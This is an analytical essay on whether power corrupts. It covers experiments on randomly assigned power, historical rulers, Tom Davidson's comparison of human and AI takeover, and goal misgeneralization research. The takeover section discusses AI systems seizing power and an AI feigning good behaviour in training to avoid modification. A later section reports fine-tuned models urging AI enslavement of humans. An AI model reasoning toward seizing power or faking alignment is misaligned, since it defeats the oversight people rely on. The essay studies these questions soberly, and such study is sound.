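A leader's satisfaction depends on what he starts with, how much he takes, and what he gains from each unit. Each unit beyond the most that others would accept as fair also causes him discomfort, which may depend on his power. He will take more than his fair share if the gain from each extra unit is greater than the discomfort.

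In ordinary life he also faces punishment, with an expected penalty of s for each extra unit, so he exceeds the norm only if g is greater than c + s. Suppose g is 5, c is 3 and s is 4. He keeps to the norm because c + s is 7, which is more than 5. If nobody can punish him, s falls to zero and he starts exceeding the norm, although his conscience, c, is unchanged. Someone whose c is 6 would still keep to it.

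Choosing a ruler at random would have different results depending on which explanation is right:

| Explanation | What differs or changes | How a randomly chosen ruler would behave |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people seek power | Those who rise have a low c | Like an average person facing the same penalties |
| Power changes people | c falls | Normally at first, then worse, even if the penalties remain |
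| Penalties disappear | s falls | Worse as soon as the penalties go, and better if they return |

If ambition were the whole problem, choosing officials by lot would solve it. Ancient Athens chose most of its officials this way. If power gradually changes people, short terms of office would help. If people abuse power because they no longer face penalties, voters can learn little from a candidate's decent record before taking office, unless the candidate behaved decently when nobody could have stopped him from doing otherwise.

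### Handing out power at random

When an experiment assigns power at random, differences between the groups can't be explained by who sought power. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers from a distance. Half of them could give raises, cut pay or transfer people, while the rest could only persuade. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, reports that the students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. They also thought less of their workers. Only 35% wanted to meet their worker for a coffee, compared with 79% of the supervisors without those powers.

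The gap in persuasion is weaker evidence of corruption than it seems, because supervisors without powers could use only persuasion, and offering a raise isn't corrupt. The low opinion that supervisors with powers had of their workers is more worrying. They were also less likely to believe that the workers were self-motivated, which is a natural inference after paying them to try hard.

When MacLellan repeated the experiment on a small scale, hardly anyone used such powers, whether or not he had granted them. His result is based on only 28 attempts at leadership, which is too few to overturn the original. He suggests that ideas about good management may have changed. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, is also weak evidence. Recordings that became widely known decades later show that the researchers had urged the guards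 to be tough.

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory to explain such effects. They argued that power makes people attend to rewards and act on impulse, while a lack of power makes them watchful and cautious, since others can hurt them. On this theory, powerful people may do harm without becoming cruel, because they stop noticing how their actions affect others.

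In much of the research behind this idea, people only remembered or imagined having power, and some of the results have not held up. In one well-known study, people drew the letter E on their own foreheads. Those led to feel powerful were more likely than those led to feel powerless to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Some twenty laboratories repeated a related test of perspective-taking in a project called Many Labs 3 and found almost no effect. In a study of 200 people, Eva Ranehill and colleagues found that "power poses" made participants feel more powerful but, contrary to an earlier study, did not change their hormone levels or appetite for risk.

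Claims about social class are also disputed. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that upper-class people behaved less ethically, for instance by cutting off other drivers. But Martin Korndörfer and colleagues analysed large surveys and found that people of higher class were, if anything, more likely to give and volunteer. In a Dutch field experiment, wealthy households returned misdelivered envelopes containing money more often than poor households, probably because they needed the money less. Wealth isn't the same as power over people, so these results provide little evidence about rulers, but they weaken the case that privilege generally makes people selfish.

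Bendahan and colleagues gave people control over real money. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 leaders from 478 Swiss business students. Each leader decided how to pay either one or three anonymous followers sitting in the same room. A leader could keep the standard payments, make them more equal, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60. Half the leaders could also choose to take 150, which cost the followers 180.

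Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of taking extra. The chance was 61% for leaders with more followers, 59% for those with more options, and 78% for those with both.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had agreed to. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% said to take extra. The researchers then told everyone the result. Each of the 168 leaders made 15 decisions. After the fifth, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after the tenth they gained access to the greediest option. Among leaders who had said that taking extra was wrong, 81% of those who gained power took extra at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of those who gained none.

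The 53% figure is as important as the 81%. Those leaders had gained no power, but their followers couldn't retaliate or find out who they were. For a few dollars, more than half still broke a rule they had recently endorsed. The experiment had no group that faced penalties, so it can't show how many would have behaved better if someone could have punished them.

Since neither group faced penalties, the loss of penalties can't explain the difference between them. Bendahan and colleagues think power reduced the discomfort of breaking the norm. But extra power also changed the choice. Taking 50 points made a single follower lose 60, but made three followers lose only 20 each, so some leaders with three may have felt that they did nobody much harm. The additional option also tripled what a leader could gain. The results are relevant to rulers because anyone who gains real power will face larger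 temptations and victims who each lose less. But the results don't establish that a few minutes of power changed anyone's character.

Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but gaining power increased their taking as much as it did other leaders'. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone, though that result comes from one fairly small sample. Mead (2018) also uses testosterone to explain why only some people misuse power, and suggests that a growing sense of entitlement may link the two.

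Some evidence suggests that character can protect people from the bad effects of power. Bendahan and colleagues note that Katherine DeCelles and others found in 2012 that power made people more self-interested if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves. In another experiment, described by MacLellan, participants divided work between themselves and an absent person. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges gave the other person more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves. Sturm and Antonakis conclude that the effects of power are not always bad.

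This is hard to reconcile with the result on honesty. Perhaps moral identity protects people better than honesty does, or perhaps the protection works only when little is at stake. Nobody has tested whether the protection would last for years.

A field experiment described by Foulk followed 108 managers over ten working days rather than a single session. On five of those days, the managers did an exercise that made them feel powerful, and the researchers compared how each manager treated people on those days and on the others. The results largely supported Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt. The managers' formal authority didn't change, so the feeling of power alone seems to have made a difference. But all of them still had bosses, colleagues and employment law to consider.

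### Rulers with few limits

Real rulers have had far more at stake than students, but hardly any of them got power at random. Hereditary monarchs come closest, since they did not have to compete for it. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865, and for over twenty years he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. He had to work with a parliament and ministers in Belgium but faced almost no legal limits in the Congo. His agents there forced people to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and killing, and the population may have fallen by millions.

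Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character alone can't explain the contrast between them. The comparison is imperfect, because he had schemed to get the Congo, never went there, and shared the racism of most Europeans of his time. He was also still subject to some outside pressure, and an international campaign forced him to give up the territory in 1908.

Statistical studies also suggest that who rules matters more where weak institutions put few limits on the ruler. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. Economic growth often rose or fell after an autocrat died, but it did not change noticeably after a democratic leader died.

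Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that the longer a dictator stays in power, the more slowly the country's economy tends to grow and the weaker its institutions tend to be. Erica Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships become more repressive as the leader gathers power into his own hands. Both findings fit the view that power gradually changes people, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that a ruler removes one check after another and does more as he finds he can. A ruler may also concentrate power and arrest his opponents because he fears a coup, in which case neither causes the other.

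Some rulers have given up power. George Washington resigned as commander of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms, when he could probably have stayed. The fourth king of Bhutan pushed for a constitution his subjects were not asking for, then abdicated in 2006. These cases suggest that internal restraint exists, but a ruler who gives up office may still have treated the powerless badly. The Roman dictator Sulla also resigned, after publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

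Washington is a harder case than he first appears, because he held people in slavery all his adult life. He tried for years to recover Ona Judge, a young woman who had escaped from his household, and he freed the people he owned only in his will. He showed remarkable restraint towards fellow citizens, whose good opinion he wanted and who could have resisted him, but he behaved much like other owners towards people who had almost no legal means of resisting.

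Slavery may be the closest history comes to a test of how ordinary people use near-total power, since many owners inherited theirs. Millions of people accepted that power and used it. But they had grown up among others who told them it was right, so their example doesn't show how much of their behavior came from having power and how much from a bad moral education.

### Why the record stops short

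Neither the students nor the dictators had the kind of power at issue. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and guards, any of whom may refuse to obey. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Someone whose soldiers and workers were obedient machines would not need anyone's cooperation. The writer Wei Dai worries that AI could give people this kind of power faster than their morals develop.

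The experimental results can't simply be extrapolated to unprecedented power. In the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, each increase in power raised the chance of taking extra by about 20 percentage points, from 39% to around 60% and then to 78%. Two more steps of that size would bring it to 118%. The trend has to level off, and it matters a great deal whether that happens at 80% or at 100%. About a fifth of the powerful leaders in the second experiment never took extra, but nobody knows whether they would have resisted if more than a few dollars had been at stake.

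There are reasons to expect a ruler to behave worse if his power is unprecedented. No external checks would remain, and he could do things that no tyrant has been able to do. He would also get little honest feedback, so he could sincerely believe that he was kind.

But behaviour could also improve. Many dictators have killed people because they were afraid of losing power, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear. Generosity would also cost him almost nothing if machines made the world enormously rich. In the model's terms, his gain g from further taking would shrink along with the penalty s, so even a weak conscience might be enough to restrain him. These changes would not help anyone he wanted to hurt for its own sake or anyone he had forgotten.

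### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025), Tom Davidson uses a pessimistic view of human nature to compare two disasters, one in which a person or small group uses AI to take control of the world and one in which AI systems take control themselves. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

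Davidson starts with how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and life still often does. The developers of an AI can watch it far more closely than a society can watch a person, and can try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson thought the AI systems of the time were already kinder and more honest than most people.

But as Davidson recognises, we should compare the people and AIs who would actually seize power, since most never would. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people and 90% of AI systems would rule decently. Given the opportunity, decent people and decent AIs each have a 1% chance of seizing power, while the other people have a 10% chance and the other AIs a 50% chance. Of those who seized power, only 13% of the humans and 15% of the AIs would be decent, so the AIs' advantage would shrink from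 30 percentage points to about 2.

Davidson replies that an AI with good values might still seize power if its developers failed to make it accept human control. If decent AIs had a 5% chance of seizing power instead of 1%, 47% of the AIs that did so would be decent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely decent AIs are to seize power, which nobody knows.

He adds that people who seize power are likely to be unusually self-absorbed and ruthless, and that humans can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI has no obvious reason to be. He concedes that a human ruler might become kinder once secure. He also expects future AI systems to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, which could leave them with goals of little value to anyone.

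Readers raised several objections to the argument in the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Some denied that good behaviour in training is much evidence of what an AI wants. They argued that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well whatever it wanted, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. One commenter compared such an AI to an alien who has learned our language and realised that we will kill it if it is not nice.

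The same doubt arises about the !Kung hunter who says he is no good at hunting. His modesty could be sincere, or he could be afraid of his neighbours. Another commenter suggested convincing an AI that it already controls the world and seeing whether it becomes less kind. This test would be informative if the AI believed the story, but a clever AI might not, and one that did would be in a situation quite unlike its training.

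Another objection is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent human wants extinction. A defender of Davidson replied that nobody has ever been in a position to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions, but he needed people to fight and work for him. A ruler who could replace everyone with machines wouldn't need them.

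The critic replied that people mostly want things from other people, such as love, admiration or even fear, and can't get them from an empty world. The defender expected AI companions to satisfy those wishes just as well. The grief of users who have lost AI companions gives his answer some support. But the critic also pointed out that extinction is permanent, while a world in which a tyrant keeps some people alive can still get better.

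The commenters also disagreed about whether a ruler who could take everything would do so. One of them proposed that people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so each additional dollar adds less satisfaction but always adds some. Then going from half of the world's wealth to all of it adds 0.69 units of satisfaction, while going from 99% to all of it adds only 0.01. A ruler who cared even slightly about others would leave them the last 1%, which might be plenty in a very rich world, but one who cared about nobody else would take it. The outcome would depend on whether his concern for others was weak or entirely absent, and the experiments on power don't measure differences that small.

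The evidence on human behaviour supports Davidson's premise that people often treat others worse when nobody can stop them. It can't support his ranking, because the ranking also depends on how an AI would behave with the same power and how hard it is to give an AI good values. One of his readers drew a practical lesson that doesn't depend on the ranking. Better security at AI developers would reduce the risk of a human takeover as well as an AI takeover, because people who steal an advanced AI system are likely to be people who should not have one.

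## How far the comparison with machine-learning failures holds

A decent man who becomes a tyrant and an AI that behaves well until its developers release it seem to fail in the same way. Both behaved well in one set of conditions, then badly when those conditions changed. Machine-learning researchers have precise terms for such failures, and some writers on AI safety think the terms apply to people too.

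### Two kinds of distribution shift

A trained model takes an input, x, and gives an answer, y. Its working conditions have two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each input comes up, and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the right answer to x.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each of them stays the same. A program trained on daytime photographs of pedestrians faces this at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. A program that learned in 1990 to sort houses into cheap and expensive by price would now misclassify prices it was trained on. Engineers can repair the pedestrian program by adding night photographs to its training data, but they would have to replace the house program's old examples, which are now misleading.

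Pity for the robot Nao could be either kind of error, depending on what we count as the input. If the input is only the sound of someone begging, the right response has changed, and people need to unlearn the old one. If the input also includes whether anyone is afraid, the right response is still to pity those who are. In that case, people have met a combination that used to be very rare, a plea with no fear behind it, and they need to learn more about robots.

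### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on misgeneralization uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

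In every training level, the agent had earned the same reward for going right as for getting the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall, but further tests favoured going right.

Someone who only counted coins could easily have missed the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%.

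A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Some new inputs have no right answer that training could have taught. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. A person whose values don't settle a question about trillions of people may be in a similar position, except that she has no designer whose intentions could settle it.

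Language models can also extend a narrow lesson too widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

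The same behaviour can teach different lessons depending on what the circumstances suggest about it. Children's moral education has this problem too. A girl whose parents punish her for taking sweets may learn not to steal, or she may learn to avoid being seen. Her parents won't find out which she has learned until she is in a shop without them.

### The parts and their human counterparts

| Part | The CoinRun agent | People |
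|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Levels with the coin at the right end | Situations that their ancestors, their culture and they themselves have met |
| Training signal | 10 points for reaching the coin | Reproductive success, the survival of customs, and personal rewards such as approval |
| Learned function | A choice of move for each screen | The intuition that a situation prompts |
| Intended target | Getting the coin | Nothing that everyone agrees on |

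The training inputs have the clearest counterpart, the situations our ancestors faced, but nobody has a list of those situations. Langosco and colleagues could look up where the coin was in every level, whereas anthropologists still argue about whether ancient foragers were peaceful. The training signal has at least three counterparts, and these can conflict. For example, a custom that forbids priests to marry can spread for centuries even though it lowers the fitness of everyone who keeps it.

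It is harder to find a human counterpart for the learned function. The forum post *Against most AI risk analogies* objects that people learn throughout their lives, so a forager and an office worker are more like two agents, each trained in its own surroundings, than one agent trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. This is a good objection to treating an adult's intuitions as fully formed in the Stone Age.

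Two kinds of shift remain. Inherited dispositions can influence what a child learns most easily, much as the agent learned "go right" more easily than "get the coin". People's environments can also change after they have learned from them. Someone who first talked to a fluent chatbot at fifty had spent five decades learning about conversation from human beings, so she did train in one environment and move to another.

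The comparison is weakest where it assumes an intended goal. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, so an agent that ignores the coin has clearly failed. Natural selection has no intentions. Langosco and colleagues compare their agent with human beings, who care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, but hardly anyone concludes that people should care less about love. Anyone who calls a human intuition a misgeneralization must first choose a standard of correctness, and machine learning does not help with that choice.

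### A voice that asks for help

Suppose a woman's phone asks her, in a trembling human voice, not to delete the program that is speaking.

Until recently, nearly every voice asking for help belonged to a person, so those voices are her training inputs. The training signal came from the consequences of how people responded. Parents who ignored a crying baby were more likely to lose it, and friends who ignored each other's troubles stopped being friends. She could have learned to help whoever *sounds* distressed or whoever *is* distressed. While the sound and the distress went together, both rules would have worked equally well, as "go right" and "get the coin" did.

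Suppose her own standard is to help those who suffer. If she keeps the program out of pity when nothing in the phone can suffer, she makes the same mistake as the agent that ran to an empty wall. If she deletes another program that suffers but has no voice, she fails to help something her standard covers, much as the agent ran past the coin.

Her experience is more varied than the agent's, though. She has heard actors scream and dolls say "Mama", and has known people who suffered in silence. If a few unusual levels in every hundred can correct an agent, such exceptions may have taught her to consider more than the voice. Most of the people who heard Nao beg still switched it off, so a plea doesn't fully determine what people do. But everyone she has known to suffer silently had a body, so she can infer little about software from them.

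The comparison is also limited because researchers can see on the screen whether an agent reaches the coin, while the woman can't see whether anything in her phone is afraid, however long she thinks about it. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without further reward and went back for a coin in a situation where the ordinary agent got stuck, so the researchers could see that it had improved.

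### Wei Dai's argument and the replies

Wei Dai drew the comparison in a 2018 forum post. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. Dai thought an AI that was sincerely trying to help could put people in situations so new that their values gave "essentially random answers". It might also offer them pleasures they couldn't resist, or persuade them with wrong moral arguments.

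This would be a problem even for an AI that did exactly what its developers hoped. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want. If you want to do something foolish in a strange situation, such an AI will help you do it.

One commenter on Dai's post, probably Christiano, agreed that people behave badly on some inputs but asked what the analogy added to that. He thought the details of the human problem and its possible solutions were quite different from those in machine learning. Dai answered that the comparison had changed his estimate of how common the failures were. He had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly outside it.

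The comparison alone can't establish the range of situations in which people's moral intuitions are sensible. We would have to study people to find that out. Machine-learning systems differ greatly in how well they cope with new inputs, and a little more variety in training made the CoinRun agent far more reliable.

The size of the region may also matter less than it seems to. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Similarly, someone whose intuitions would be useless on most imaginable planets can still live well on this one. This doesn't resolve Dai's worry, because he expects AI to change which situations people meet faster than they can adjust.

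Rohin Shah, who summarised Dai's ideas in his Alignment Newsletter, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. He expected quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong anywhere outside of current environments", but thought that people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when an input is misleading them. He said explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from the ancestral ones, whereas adversarial examples fool image classifiers with pictures very close to their training data.

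Dai replied that reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly discussion, but that it is often wrong before then, and perhaps only a few people are good enough at it. He thought an extremely persuasive but wrong argument might do to reasoning what an adversarial example does to a classifier. He accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but objected that both can be wrong in the same direction, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggested that Nazism and cults had succeeded this way with only human persuaders. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist, but still thought the success of reasoning made the case less clear than Dai supposed.

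Shah's best evidence comes from fields where people can see their mistakes. Reasoning took people to the Moon, where no ancestor had been, but the engineers could test their rockets, and a bad calculation could make one explode. Moral reasoning seldom gets such feedback, so the success of reasoning in engineering is only modest evidence that we can trust moral reasoning about digital minds.

Another commenter asked how anyone's values could be wrong about a strange case, since there seemed to be nothing to check them against except those same values. Dai said it didn't seem right to treat a random response as what a person really values. He later suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of a situation instead of to the situation itself. If so, someone can have sound values but an inaccurate picture of the situation. He thought ineffective charities might succeed by fooling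 the part of the mind that estimates how much good a gift will do. A donor fooled in this way would need to correct only her beliefs about the charity, not her wish to help.

Dai also proposed that AI systems could learn from idealised people, kept in a safe and familiar environment with all their needs met. In machine-learning terms, this would keep the situations these people face close to their training inputs. Shah objected that in many circumstances he would rather trust real people with something at stake than idealised ones reasoning from afar. He has a point, because people most need advice on unfamiliar cases, which the idealised people would still have to imagine.

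### How people differ from the agent

The CoinRun agent stopped learning when its training ended. People keep learning, as the change in attitudes towards gay people shows, but this helps only where they find out that they were wrong. Continued learning also isn't unique to people, since the agent that went back for the coin was still learning.

People can also respond to explanations and arguments. A woman who learns that her phone's plea came from a script can take this into account at once, without having to practice on hundreds of similar pleas. The CoinRun agent could not be given an explanation of this kind. Language models can follow explanations and reason in words, so this is a difference between people and one simple agent more than between people and machines.

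Disagreement can expose an error that one person would have missed, provided that people don't all make the same one. Shah mentioned that adversarial examples that fool one image-recognition network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. People's inherited dispositions are much more alike than those networks are. People differ more in upbringing, so someone raised in another culture may be a better check on a learned prejudice than on a response to crying that nearly everyone shares.

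People sometimes notice that a case is new. Someone who reads about a thousand copies of Ruth voting in one election knows immediately that ordinary rules may not apply. The CoinRun agent showed no sign of detecting that its situation was new, and a person listening to a warm voice on the phone might not notice either, because nothing about the conversation feels strange. The sense of novelty is probably least useful when a new thing closely imitates an old one.

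### Signs that an intuition is out of its range

People may notice that their values are misfiring only some of the time, or only after they have done some damage. If so, better warning signs would be worth having, even if they were imperfect. One commenter on Dai's post considered only the extremes, and thought the problem might be either unsolvable, because people can never tell when their values are misfiring, or nonexistent, because they can always tell and so are already immune.

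Someone who judges a policy differently when she hears about deaths instead of lives saved is responding to wording that she herself would call irrelevant. She can easily check for this framing effect by describing the case both ways before deciding. But framing also affects familiar choices that people are competent to make. Shoppers, for example, prefer mince labelled 75% lean to mince labelled 25% fat. A framing effect therefore shows that an intuition is unsteady, but it doesn't show that the situation is too novel for people to judge.

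Some framing effects aren't errors. A doctor who says that most patients survive an operation may be hinting that she recommends it, and a patient who picks up the hint is listening well. Framing effects can also be absent when a sign of error is most needed. The woman might pity her phone just as much no matter how anyone described it.

When a strong feeling and a careful argument conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Suppose a clever friend argues that a man owes nothing to his elderly mother because he never agreed to her raising him. The man can't find the flaw, but the idea of abandoning her still horrifies him. If he treats the conflict as a sign that his intuition has failed, he will be easily misled by the persuasive but wrong arguments that worried Dai.

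Deliberation also has weaknesses. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) examined six kinds of task on which people do worse when they think in words, including spotting a logical inconsistency and combining many features into one decision. AI models also did worse when they reasoned step by step on three of the six, including learning categories with exceptions. On the other three, the models' results differed from people's. None of the tasks involved morality, but moral decisions often involve exceptions and many features. A conflict between feeling and argument is therefore a reason to examine both.

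People get no warning from a conflict between feeling and reasoning when they reason only to justify the feeling. Slave owners who wrote long defences of slavery felt no such conflict, because they were arguing for what they already wanted to believe.

**A cue that no longer indicates what mattered.** This is the most informative of the three because it identifies what has gone wrong. It explains both the turtle hatchlings' behavior and the pity for Nao. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pleading voices someone hears belong to a person in real distress. If machines that feel nothing add another 400 pleading voices for every 100 of these, the share falls to 19%. Someone who still trusted every plea would be wrong about four times out of five.

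To use this sign, people have to know what the cue used to indicate and whether it still does, and they can be confidently wrong about both. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. They feared that the drugs were dangerous, but many also believed that a newborn's reactions were reflexes and not signs of pain. They therefore dismissed crying, a reliable cue in older children, while the nurses and parents who simply felt that the babies were in pain were right. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications than babies who did not.

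Anyone who explains away a machine's plea uses the same kind of argument. It is strong for Nao, because an experimenter knew exactly where the words came from. It is weaker for a system whose workings nobody fully understands, and would be weaker still for an exact copy of a human brain.

An alarm also has to lead to some action. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distribution shift is inevitable and that nobody can write down in advance a reward that is correct everywhere. He therefore wants AI systems to detect unfamiliar inputs and respond cautiously. People can often do the same. The woman can leave the program on her phone, since it takes up little space and she can delete it later. The officials in Ruth's town have no cautious option, because they have to count the votes the next morning and may do a serious wrong whether they admit the thousand copies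 or turn them away.
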